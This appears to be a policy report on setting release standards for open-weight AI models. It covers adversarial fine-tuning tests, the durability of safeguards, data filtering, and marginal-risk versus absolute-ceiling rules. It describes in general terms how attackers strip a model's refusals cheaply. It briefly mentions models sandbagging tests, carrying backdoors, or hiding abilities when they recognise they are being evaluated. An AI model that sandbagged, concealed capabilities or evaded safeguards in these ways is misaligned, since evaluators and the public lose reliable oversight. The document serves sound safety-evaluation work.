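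Europe has adopted some of the international texts. JTC 21 adopted the risk guidance unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). The Slovenian edition of the European version of 42001, CEN's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026, almost two and a half years after the original. India issued its edition of 42001 after only seven months. The standards adopted so far leave the release limit to the developer. If ISO and the IEC ever agreed on a limit, national bodies could spread it in the same way.

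### The Berkeley profile

A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to make this general guidance more specific. Its *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sets out practices mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models. The profile builds on 23894 and on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three documents are voluntary.

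The profile keeps NIST's four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and marks some steps under them as minimum expectations. A developer should set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explicitly decide whether to proceed at each major stage of development or deployment. It should identify foreseeable misuse, including help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It should also have testers attack the model to find dangerous capabilities, and track important risks that nobody can yet measure. The company in the example would have had to look for dangerous capabilities instead of just counting refusals.

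The 2025 version added material on sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test of dangerous capabilities. It also covers the possibility that developers can't remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Both problems are worse for open weights, because a developer that discovers either one after release can't withdraw the model.

Barrett and colleagues list "structured access or staged release" among the controls to use where appropriate. With structured access, people use a model through a channel the developer controls. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step as evidence comes in. For an open-weight developer, this would mean hosting the model first and publishing the weights later if the results were good enough.

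Other parts of the profile also support caution before publication. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's advice to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. They also cover a NIST category on ways to deactivate a system that behaves contrary to its intended use. An open-weight developer can fully stop deployment or deactivate a model only before releasing the weights. The profile also gives responsibility for managing a risk to whoever has substantially more information or ability to act than others in the supply chain, which before publication is the original developer.

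The profile is clearly better than ISO/IEC 23894 for this purpose, but developers still set their own risk thresholds. So two companies could follow the same steps, get the same test results and make opposite decisions about releasing the weights.

A developer could combine the profile with 42001, which allows organisations to add controls from existing sources. Its release criteria could limit how much dangerous help a model can give and require testing the model with its refusals removed. An auditor could then check each release against the limit, and a release above it would breach the company's own rules and probably 42001. The company could still raise the limit before its next release unless a law or contract prevented this.

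## What can be tested before the weights are released?

Evaluators can measure how much dangerous help a model gives once somebody has removed its refusals, and how much more it gives after extra training in a dangerous subject. OpenAI did both before it published gpt-oss in 2025. Nobody can yet reliably measure how long a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker, and most developers of open-weight models test much less than OpenAI did.

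### Why testing the shipped model is not enough

Counting refusals shows a developer only how its model behaves for people who leave it unmodified, which can be misleading. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss written questions about every stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to its release. The version meant for the public scored about 0% because it always refused, while the researchers put human experts at about 20%. After they trained the model not to refuse and gave it more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

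Removing a model's refusals takes only a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk. In a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on abliterated open-weight models, which have been modified to remove refusals. A developer can publish a separate content filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

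Testing the shipped version still has some use, because most people who download a model presumably never try to remove its refusals and filters, which protect them from accidents. But a passing result doesn't apply to the modified copies that other people make, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that no mechanism exists for evaluating those copies before someone uses them. The developer therefore has to make the most harmful copies that others are likely to make, and test them before release.

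A standard could ask for four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What evaluators do | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability with safeguards removed | Remove the refusals, usually by fine-tuning, and test the model on dangerous tasks | Estimating what an attacker gets with little effort |
| Capability after further adversarial fine-tuning | Also train the model in the dangerous subject and give it tools such as a web browser | Estimating what a skilled, well-funded attacker gets |
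| Durability of safeguards | Attack the safeguards in several ways and record how much effort each attack takes | Judging whether a safeguard slows an attacker down |
| Outside replication | Give another team the weights so that it can repeat the tests | Catching weak tests and wishful conclusions |

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's most effective internal methods.

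OpenAI began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did as well as before on general benchmarks. For biology, OpenAI trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. OpenAI also had its o3 model insert mistakes into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

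After biology training, the fine-tuned model did very well on written questions but still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model matched o3 on these tests and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

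The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice did not fix. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

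OpenAI's conclusion depended on comparing gpt-oss with o3. The company had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should be below that level too. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the judgement about o3 being right. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in protocols. o3 also fell short of experts on a new test called TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended heavily on whether these two tests measured the skill that a novice bioterrorist would lack.

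Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but deliberately did not fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The results therefore understate what an attacker could already do with those models, and probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to attackers' capabilities.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that also sells a fine-tuning service, ran a narrower study before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The study corresponds to the first step of the gpt-oss study, but the company describes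 no further training to make the models better at biology or hacking. It also gives its conclusions without scores, so outsiders can't tell how close Inkling came to any limit.

Both companies could say they had done adversarial fine-tuning, but OpenAI's test was much harder. A standard that used the term without defining it would let developers choose the easier version.

The easier version of the test may be good enough in some cases. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser, both of which a smaller developer could reproduce. But gpt-oss had already been trained extensively before the study, and a model with less training might have more room to improve. One good result from the easier test on gpt-oss therefore shouldn't be taken as proof that the test is good enough for every developer.

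### Who checks the developer's results

METR's review of the methods in OpenAI's gpt-oss study is the most detailed public example of an outside check. METR read an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. It did not run the tests or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

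The review nevertheless improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated model performance, so OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. It also added the protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data after METR asked for practice material closer to the test.

OpenAI did not fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". It said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore examine the scores without knowing what score would have stopped the release. A test is much more convincing if the developer has written down beforehand what would count as failing.

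Thinking Machines brought in four outside organisations before release:

| Tester | What it looked for in Inkling |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous help with weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

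This covers more subjects than the gpt-oss study did. The company's own tests were also broad, using harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. But only FAR.AI examined the weapons and hacking risks that would be hardest to undo after release, and Thinking Machines did the fine-tuning study itself. The company says the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The second finding is easy to achieve if existing models have poor safeguards.

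Neither case was a full replication, in which an independent team gets the weights, removes the model's safeguards with its own methods and publishes whatever it finds. Any team can do this once the weights are public. Before release, the developer has to trust the evaluators not to leak the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a possible arrangement in which evaluators can't directly see the weights and the developer can't see which tests they run. It calls such infrastructure feasible but says developers have put in place less than is possible.

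*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, reviews how developers evaluated open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation" and checks each model family against four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4. Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

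Those totals don't show how many of the 37 families went through an adversarial fine-tuning test. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release. Inkling's developer has since done so too. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent, but both indicate that a release standard would mean new work for most developers.

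### How long safeguards last

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many fine-tuning steps an attacker needs to bring back a dangerous ability. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, using a small batch of examples.

Defences that developers add after the main training have done badly. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training fails within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The difference between the inventors' results and those of other teams is a strong reason for a standard to require someone other than the developer to test durability.

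A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by adversarial fine-tuning, which the models withstood for thousands of steps. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering was over ten times as effective at resisting this as defences added later, without significantly reducing performance. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

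O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper. An attacker could give the model a search tool to find such texts. Human experts are better than novices at searching in their own field, so a lack of knowledge may still slow a model down, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a technique that makes a model unlearn dangerous material. This helped against supplied documents, but the protection failed when they fine-tuned the model.

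Filtering seems to work best when developers remove most of a scientific field, and worst against general tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people defend computers. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and larger models may need more extensive filtering because they can learn more from fewer examples.

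OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which was trained without those cuts, but the two performed similarly. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it. But it shows that a developer can truthfully say it filtered the data and still release a model that is capable in the subject. A standard should therefore require tests of what the model can do after an attack, and treat filtering as one way to pass them.

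Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material might be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how much harder. A durability result would be more useful to a government if evaluators reported the money, time, data and expertise the attack required, as well as the number of steps.

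A durability test also needs proof that the attack works. If a clumsy attack damages a model so badly that it produces nonsense, even a useless defence will look strong. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence meant to deceive people who strip a model's refusals, has a good control for this. The researchers first attacked each model without the defence and checked that enough of its harmful answers were true. They also registered their rules before measuring and dated any changes. A standard could easily require both precautions.

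### When a reassuring result is wrong

Failing to draw an ability out of a model doesn't prove the model lacks it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that their hacking examples included no real, previously unknown security flaws. They used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several AI agents. They also didn't add the filtered documents back to the training data, as a patient attacker might.

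The type of attacker OpenAI considered also leaves a gap in its tests. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider a better-funded organisation that changes the model for innocent reasons. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for drug research and publish the result. A malicious user could then start from a model much better at biology than the one OpenAI tested.

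The weights stay the same after release, but a later user can add better search, specialist software or a larger team of agents. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning can raise a model well above its advertised ability. Epoch AI found in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was already public, that the model could turn Firefox fixes into exploits. A standard could require a safety margin between the tested score and the limit to allow for later gains, though nobody has a good method for deciding how large it should be.

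Results can also differ between laboratories for trivial reasons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models with the same data and settings and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They also tested changes to the data and to how randomly the model chose its words. Each change affected the safety scores, often substantially. If a standard allowed a single run, two honest laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Requiring several runs and judging the model by its worst result would cost more but make it harder to pass by luck.

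Some models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' internal ability to distinguish a test from real use scales predictably with their size. A model that can tell the difference could hide a dangerous ability until after release. Adversarial fine-tuning should help, because training that rewards correct answers penalises a model for holding back. But evaluators would still have to check that the training had worked, and the largest models, which matter most, may be the hardest to check.

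Benchmarks also become outdated. Once a model beats experts on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a useful reference tool from a dangerous assistant, and o3 had already beaten them on three of the four tests. Questions that appear online can also end up in a later model's training data. To avoid this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench by asking scientists with doctorates to write up protocols they had used in the lab that were not available online. After quality checks, it kept 52 protocols with three questions each, and 12 experts answered a sample to set the human baseline. This work is slow and expensive, and someone would have to repeat it whenever the questions leaked or models beat the experts on them.

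Some errors make models look more dangerous than they are. Most of OpenAI's biology tests measure harmless skills that a weapon-maker would also need, such as working out why an experiment failed. A high score doesn't show that a novice with the model could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. People who call release standards premature have a fair point, because a strict limit on scores in such a test could block a useful model without preventing any attack.

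### What small developers can afford

If a standard required every developer to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget, only rich companies could publish weights. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing excessive burdens. It is hard to decide which developers can safely do less testing.

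Every developer could first remove the model's refusals, which costs a few hundred dollars, and run the stripped model on existing benchmarks, which costs little more. If it is far weaker than models that have been public for a year, the developer could reasonably stop there. A university releasing a small model for studying grammar would finish in a few days. A developer whose stripped model comes close to those older models would have to do the expensive fine-tuning, perhaps with help from a government institute or a shared laboratory.

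The exemption should depend on what the model can do, not on the size of the company. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. In that case, a permanent exemption for start-ups would cover some of the models that most need testing.

Better science would also reduce the cost of testing. No one can afford exhaustive testing, because evaluators can vary the data, the number of steps and the training method almost without limit. They can also compress a model or merge it with another, which may weaken its safeguards in ways that fine-tuning tests would miss. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which attacks are redundant. If researchers could show that five well-chosen attacks reveal nearly all the weaknesses that fifty would, small developers would benefit most.

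### Which methods are ready for a standard

AISI rates data filtering and full-access audits among the most important techniques for open weights. In a full-access audit, outside evaluators can modify the model as an attacker would. AISI describes its ratings as its technical staff's best guesses, and it helped develop the filtering method it recommends. An important technique may also not be mature enough to standardise. Casper and colleagues report that there are no standard procedures yet for testing modified models, and that the two recent toolkits for this cover only part of what attackers can do.

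A standard could already require developers to test a model with its refusals removed. Researchers have run this test on many models, it is affordable, and evaluators can confirm that the removal worked by checking that the model no longer refuses. The standard could also immediately require developers to disclose what attacker they assumed, how much computing they used, which tools they gave the model, how many runs they did and what result would have stopped the release. AISI has already written an example checklist of questions for open-weight releases. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often leave out how much data they filtered. Developers already have that figure, so reporting it would take almost no effort.

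Further adversarial fine-tuning is only partly ready to be standardised as a test. A standard could require developers of the most capable models to put a stated minimum of effort into it and to let an outside team repeat it. It shouldn't prescribe one fixed recipe, because developers could pass by building a shallow defence against that recipe. Leaving the recipe open relies heavily on the evaluators' judgement and makes certificates harder to compare, but these are smaller problems than a precise test that measures the wrong thing.

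Filtering training data is mature enough to recommend, but its results vary too much to prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that developers share filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer gains from training on it. Shared filters would also help smaller companies that couldn't build their own.

Durability scores are not ready for use in a standard, because safeguards that survive one attack often fall to another. Evaluators can report how a safeguard failed and how much effort the attack took, but they can't yet certify that a safeguard will withstand a given level of effort. The same is true of training methods intended to make a model tamper-resistant. A standard that gave developers credit for such methods today would probably reward defences that somebody will break within weeks.

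A staged release, in which the developer hosts the model for a period before releasing the weights, requires no new science. Thinking Machines proposes adding hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate step. Hosting lets the developer see what people try to do with the model and gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the weights. The evidence from this period is limited because an attacker who expects the weights to be public in three months has good reason to wait.

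## Where should the line for release be drawn?

A standard can compare a model's test results with what people can already get elsewhere or with a fixed limit, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Judging a model by what it adds avoids pointless bans, but it allows the danger to grow without limit as long as each release adds only a little. For the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, a standard therefore also needs a fixed limit, although nobody yet knows exactly where to set it.

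### Two rules

Let H be a model's worst score on a test of dangerous help, after evaluators have removed its safeguards and trained it further. Let B, the baseline, be the score of the best alternative already available, and M the margin by which a new model may exceed it. Under a marginal-risk rule, the developer may publish the weights if

H − B ≤ M

Under an absolute threshold with a ceiling C, the developer may publish if

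H ≤ C

Neither the marginal rule nor the ceiling rule is always stricter. Suppose the baseline is 40, the margin 5 and the ceiling 55. A model that scores 44 passes both rules. A model that scores 54 passes the ceiling rule but fails the marginal rule, because it adds 14 points. If somebody has already published a model that scores 58, a new one that scores 60 adds only 2 points, so it passes the marginal rule but fails the ceiling rule.

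The marginal rule makes sense because blocking a model barely hinders an attacker who can already get the same advice from a free one, and everyone else loses a useful tool. The rule is also less sensitive to some testing errors. If a test makes every model look ten points more dangerous than it is, the error cancels out when evaluators subtract one model's score from another's. Under a ceiling, the same error could block a harmless model.

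A ceiling is easier to plan for, because a developer knows the limit before training starts and the limit doesn't depend on what the least careful competitor has published. But it is hard to choose the number, because nobody can say how many attacks a score of 55 would lead to.

### Marginal risk in American policy

The US government adopted the marginal approach in 2024. The NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, studied open-weight models under an order from President Biden and recommended that the government monitor them without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

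NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed weights. It had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. And future open-weight models had to add to the risk from those already public. Most commenters, including Microsoft and Mozilla, agreed with this general approach. Databricks, a data and AI company, went further and argued that the benefits justified open weights even for the most advanced models.

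NTIA's test was for deciding whether the government should treat open models differently from closed ones. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular model is safe to publish, because it leaves out any danger that open and closed models share. NTIA itself warned that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" when equally unsafe ones exist.

NTIA also acknowledged that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Research on published models supplies a baseline but can't measure in advance what the next model will add, so evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the release. Adversarial fine-tuning before publication has since made this less of a problem. NTIA didn't set a ceiling but left room for something like one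 later. Under its plan, as summarised in Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would track how quickly open models match closed ones, develop benchmarks for action, and restrict access if the evidence justified it.

A marginal rule also needs a fair baseline. Suppose a closed model would score 70 with its safeguards off, but attackers using the hosted service get only enough help to score 45. The baseline should be 45. A developer that used 70 could justify releasing a model that gives attackers much more help than they can get from the hosted service. Fine-tuning only the new model, as in the gpt-oss study, is the opposite mistake, because it can exaggerate the added risk. A standard should require testers to put the same effort into the new model and the models it is compared with.

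### How small steps add up

The marginal rule's biggest flaw appears over several releases. For example, if each developer uses the full margin of 5 points and each new model becomes the baseline for the next, the baseline rises by 5 points with every release.

| Release | Baseline before it | Score | Marginal rule, margin of 5 | Ceiling of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | Pass | Pass |
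| Second | 45 | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 50 | 55 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 55 | 60 | Pass | Fail |

If the best downloadable model scores 40 and each new release adds 5 points, the baseline after n releases is 40 + 5n. Four releases raise it by 20 points, which takes about a year at one release per quarter. If each release came from a different company, each company could truthfully say that its own model changed little.

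The marginal rule also treats steps of equal size alike, though some may be more harmful than others. Going from 40 to 45 might save an expert an afternoon, while going from 55 to 60 might let a novice finish the job.

One remedy is to freeze the baseline. If it stays at 40, every future model must score 45 or less, which is the same as a fixed ceiling of 45. A compromise would be to count a model towards the baseline only after it has been public for a year. The permitted score could then rise by at most 5 points a year instead of 20, and researchers would have time to find out how people misused earlier models. But any rule that lets the baseline follow new releases will eventually permit any score.

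### If others will publish anyway

The developer of the fourth model could reply that a competitor will publish a model that scores 60 next month, so blocking this one would achieve little except to send its users to a company that may be less careful.

The argument that a competitor will soon release a similar model has some force, since blocking the model would then gain only a month. A month can be useful against hacking, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws, but it is much less useful against biological threats, because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. The prediction also tends to be self-fulfilling. If four developers each publish because they expect the other three to, all four models come out. A standard that accepted this argument should at least require evidence, such as a competitor's model that is already public and gets the same score on the same test. Developers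 who ignore every limit are a separate problem.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against setting limits in advance. It says that open weights are the only way for people to truly own an AI model, and that governments rarely act before a disaster but act fast after a small one. Closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives some warning. The essay also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as deadly before making it a thousand times as deadly, and notes that most attempts so far have killed nobody. It concludes that a small attack would come first and lead to a ban before a much deadlier one. It concedes that AI may progress so fast, and attacks may be so rare, that no small attack comes first.

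A ban after the first attack would stop the next model from being released, but every model already published would remain in circulation. Waiting for an attack is defensible for most hacking, where victims can often repair the damage, but it is much riskier for pathogens, where the first serious attack could kill a great many people.

The essay also reports that Anthropic supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". This amounts to an absolute threshold with no number attached. According to the essay, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, so Anthropic's line, if applied strictly, would soon rule out releasing the most capable ones.

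### The European "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the AI Act, contains a marginal rule under which a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, such as help with cyberattacks.

The reference model must meet these conditions:

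- It came onto the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it went through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

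- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that points to a material increase in risk.

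The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know. In the symbols above, M is close to zero. The rule applies to each benchmark separately, so a good average can't make up for one bad result.

The Code's conditions are awkward for a developer that wants to use a competitor's open-weight model as its reference. The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models and about any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Most open-weight models are released without their training data, so the developer would usually have to show that it knows enough about the model without that data.

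A closed model is also a poor reference for an open-weight one. The Code requires developers to consider differences in models' "affordances", which cover how people can access and use them. It also lists release strategy, and how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails, among the sources of risk. A developer therefore couldn't call an open-weight model similarly safe merely because a hosted model gets the same scores. On this reading, OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its closed model o3 would not have been enough by itself.

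According to the full text in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a developer that meets the conditions for a particular risk can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip six-monthly updates to its report. It may also be able to avoid publishing a summary. But meeting the conditions doesn't give it permission to publish the model, because it must still find the model's risks acceptable under its own criteria before proceeding. The marginal rule therefore determines how much scrutiny a model gets, not whether it is released. Separating these decisions is sensible, but outside evaluation is the wrong requirement to waive when a release is irreversible.

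Small increases could still accumulate under the Code if a model that used the exemptions could become the reference for the next one. The Code doesn't explicitly say whether it can. Its wording suggests not, because a new reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code treats a model that used the exemptions as having skipped parts of it. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which is too late for weights it has already published.

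Under a similar exemption in the Code, a developer need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Each stronger open-weight release therefore also reduces the number of closed models that developers must guard.

### Tiers and stages

A developer that can't safely publish a model's weights can often still offer the model in another form. Release tiers sort models by how dangerous they are, and a staged release gradually widens access to a single model.

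For the most serious risks, the Code already requires developers to define tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. In the example, a standard might let developers publish models scoring up to 45 after basic tests. Models between 45 and 55 would need outside evaluation and a hosted period before publication, and anything above 55 would stay hosted. Hospitals and businesses could still use the model at 60, but they couldn't run it on their own machines.

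Thinking Machines describes the stages in more detail than most developers:

| Access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted use | Selected defenders | Finding weaknesses and fixing systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Access to the model's inner workings | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
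| Monitored general use | The public | Seeing how people misuse the model |
| Open weights | Anyone | Full ownership and modification |

At each step, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports, which could mean keeping a model hosted indefinitely instead of publishing it. It also points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. That is a much better reason to raise a ceiling than the release of another dangerous model. For example, if software companies learn to fix flaws in hours, people can safely have a more capable hacking model.

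Thinking Machines says that its approach is "not a complete release standard". It has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what would pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, two developers could follow the same stages and still release the same model a year apart.

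### A safety case for one release

A safety case would make a release decision easier to check. In it, the developer states its main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and records what could make it wrong. Thinking Machines' argument for releasing its Inkling models has most of these parts. Its main claim is that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

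| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling is no better at dangerous tasks than models people can already download | Internal tests and four outside testers | The company gives no scores |
| Removing its refusals does not change this | Tests of versions trained to comply with harmful requests | The company describes no extra training in biology or hacking |
| Its image and audio abilities and easy customisation do not make misuse much easier | Tests with text, images and audio, and the availability of equally strong models | The company reports no trial with novices |
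| The release does not present defenders with a new problem | They already face models at or above this level | Defenders may be coping badly with those models |

The argument depends on its baseline because every claim compares Inkling with models already in circulation. It would hold even if those models were far too dangerous. A case based on an absolute threshold would also need test results showing that Inkling stays under a stated limit.

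The Code requires much the same reasoning in a developer's report to the AI Office. The developer must justify its finding that the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An open-weight developer can't withdraw the model if one of these conditions arises, so it should assume before publication that they will. For instance, if better software for running AI agents is likely within a year, the safety case has to hold with that software too.

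### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. Users can strip most safeguards from an open-weight model, so a level that requires strong ones is in practice a limit on publishing weights. The framework's section on marginal risk allows an exception. In its most criticised line, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This applies only if overall risk levels do not increase, according to The Decoder.

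In the example, OpenAI would keep to its ceiling of 55 until a competitor published a model at 60. It could then argue that a second model at 60 adds nothing, so the ceiling would become a marginal rule with a margin of zero. This answers the complaint that a ceiling penalizes only careful developers, but it also lets the least careful developer raise the limit for everyone. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. It based its decision to publish gpt-oss on both kinds of comparison.

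Meta has leaned towards the marginal approach. It told NTIA in 2024 that an assessment of open models should compare their risks with those of closed models and older technologies. Its Frontier AI Framework had reached version 1.1 by July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). But Özcan and colleagues found no commitment in the framework to publish results. Meta released what were then its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it had applied its own limits.

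Thinking Machines judged Inkling by a marginal rule, with a qualification the other two would do well to adopt. It requires that a model add no new dangerous capability, but doesn't consider that sufficient, because a model can also do harm by making an existing capability easier to use. It expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the most advanced ones, which is when a marginal rule offers the least protection.

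Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines has published a score that would have stopped its release. Many other developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

### Mistakes in both directions

Measurement error will put some models on the wrong side of any line. If measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model with a true score of 60 would pass under a ceiling of 55 about 11% of the time. The marginal rule does worse if the errors in the two scores are independent, because it depends on both measurements. A model that truly adds 10 points would pass a 5-point margin about 19% of the time, and a model that adds nothing would fail equally often. Errors that affect both scores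 equally would cancel, which would lower these two rates.

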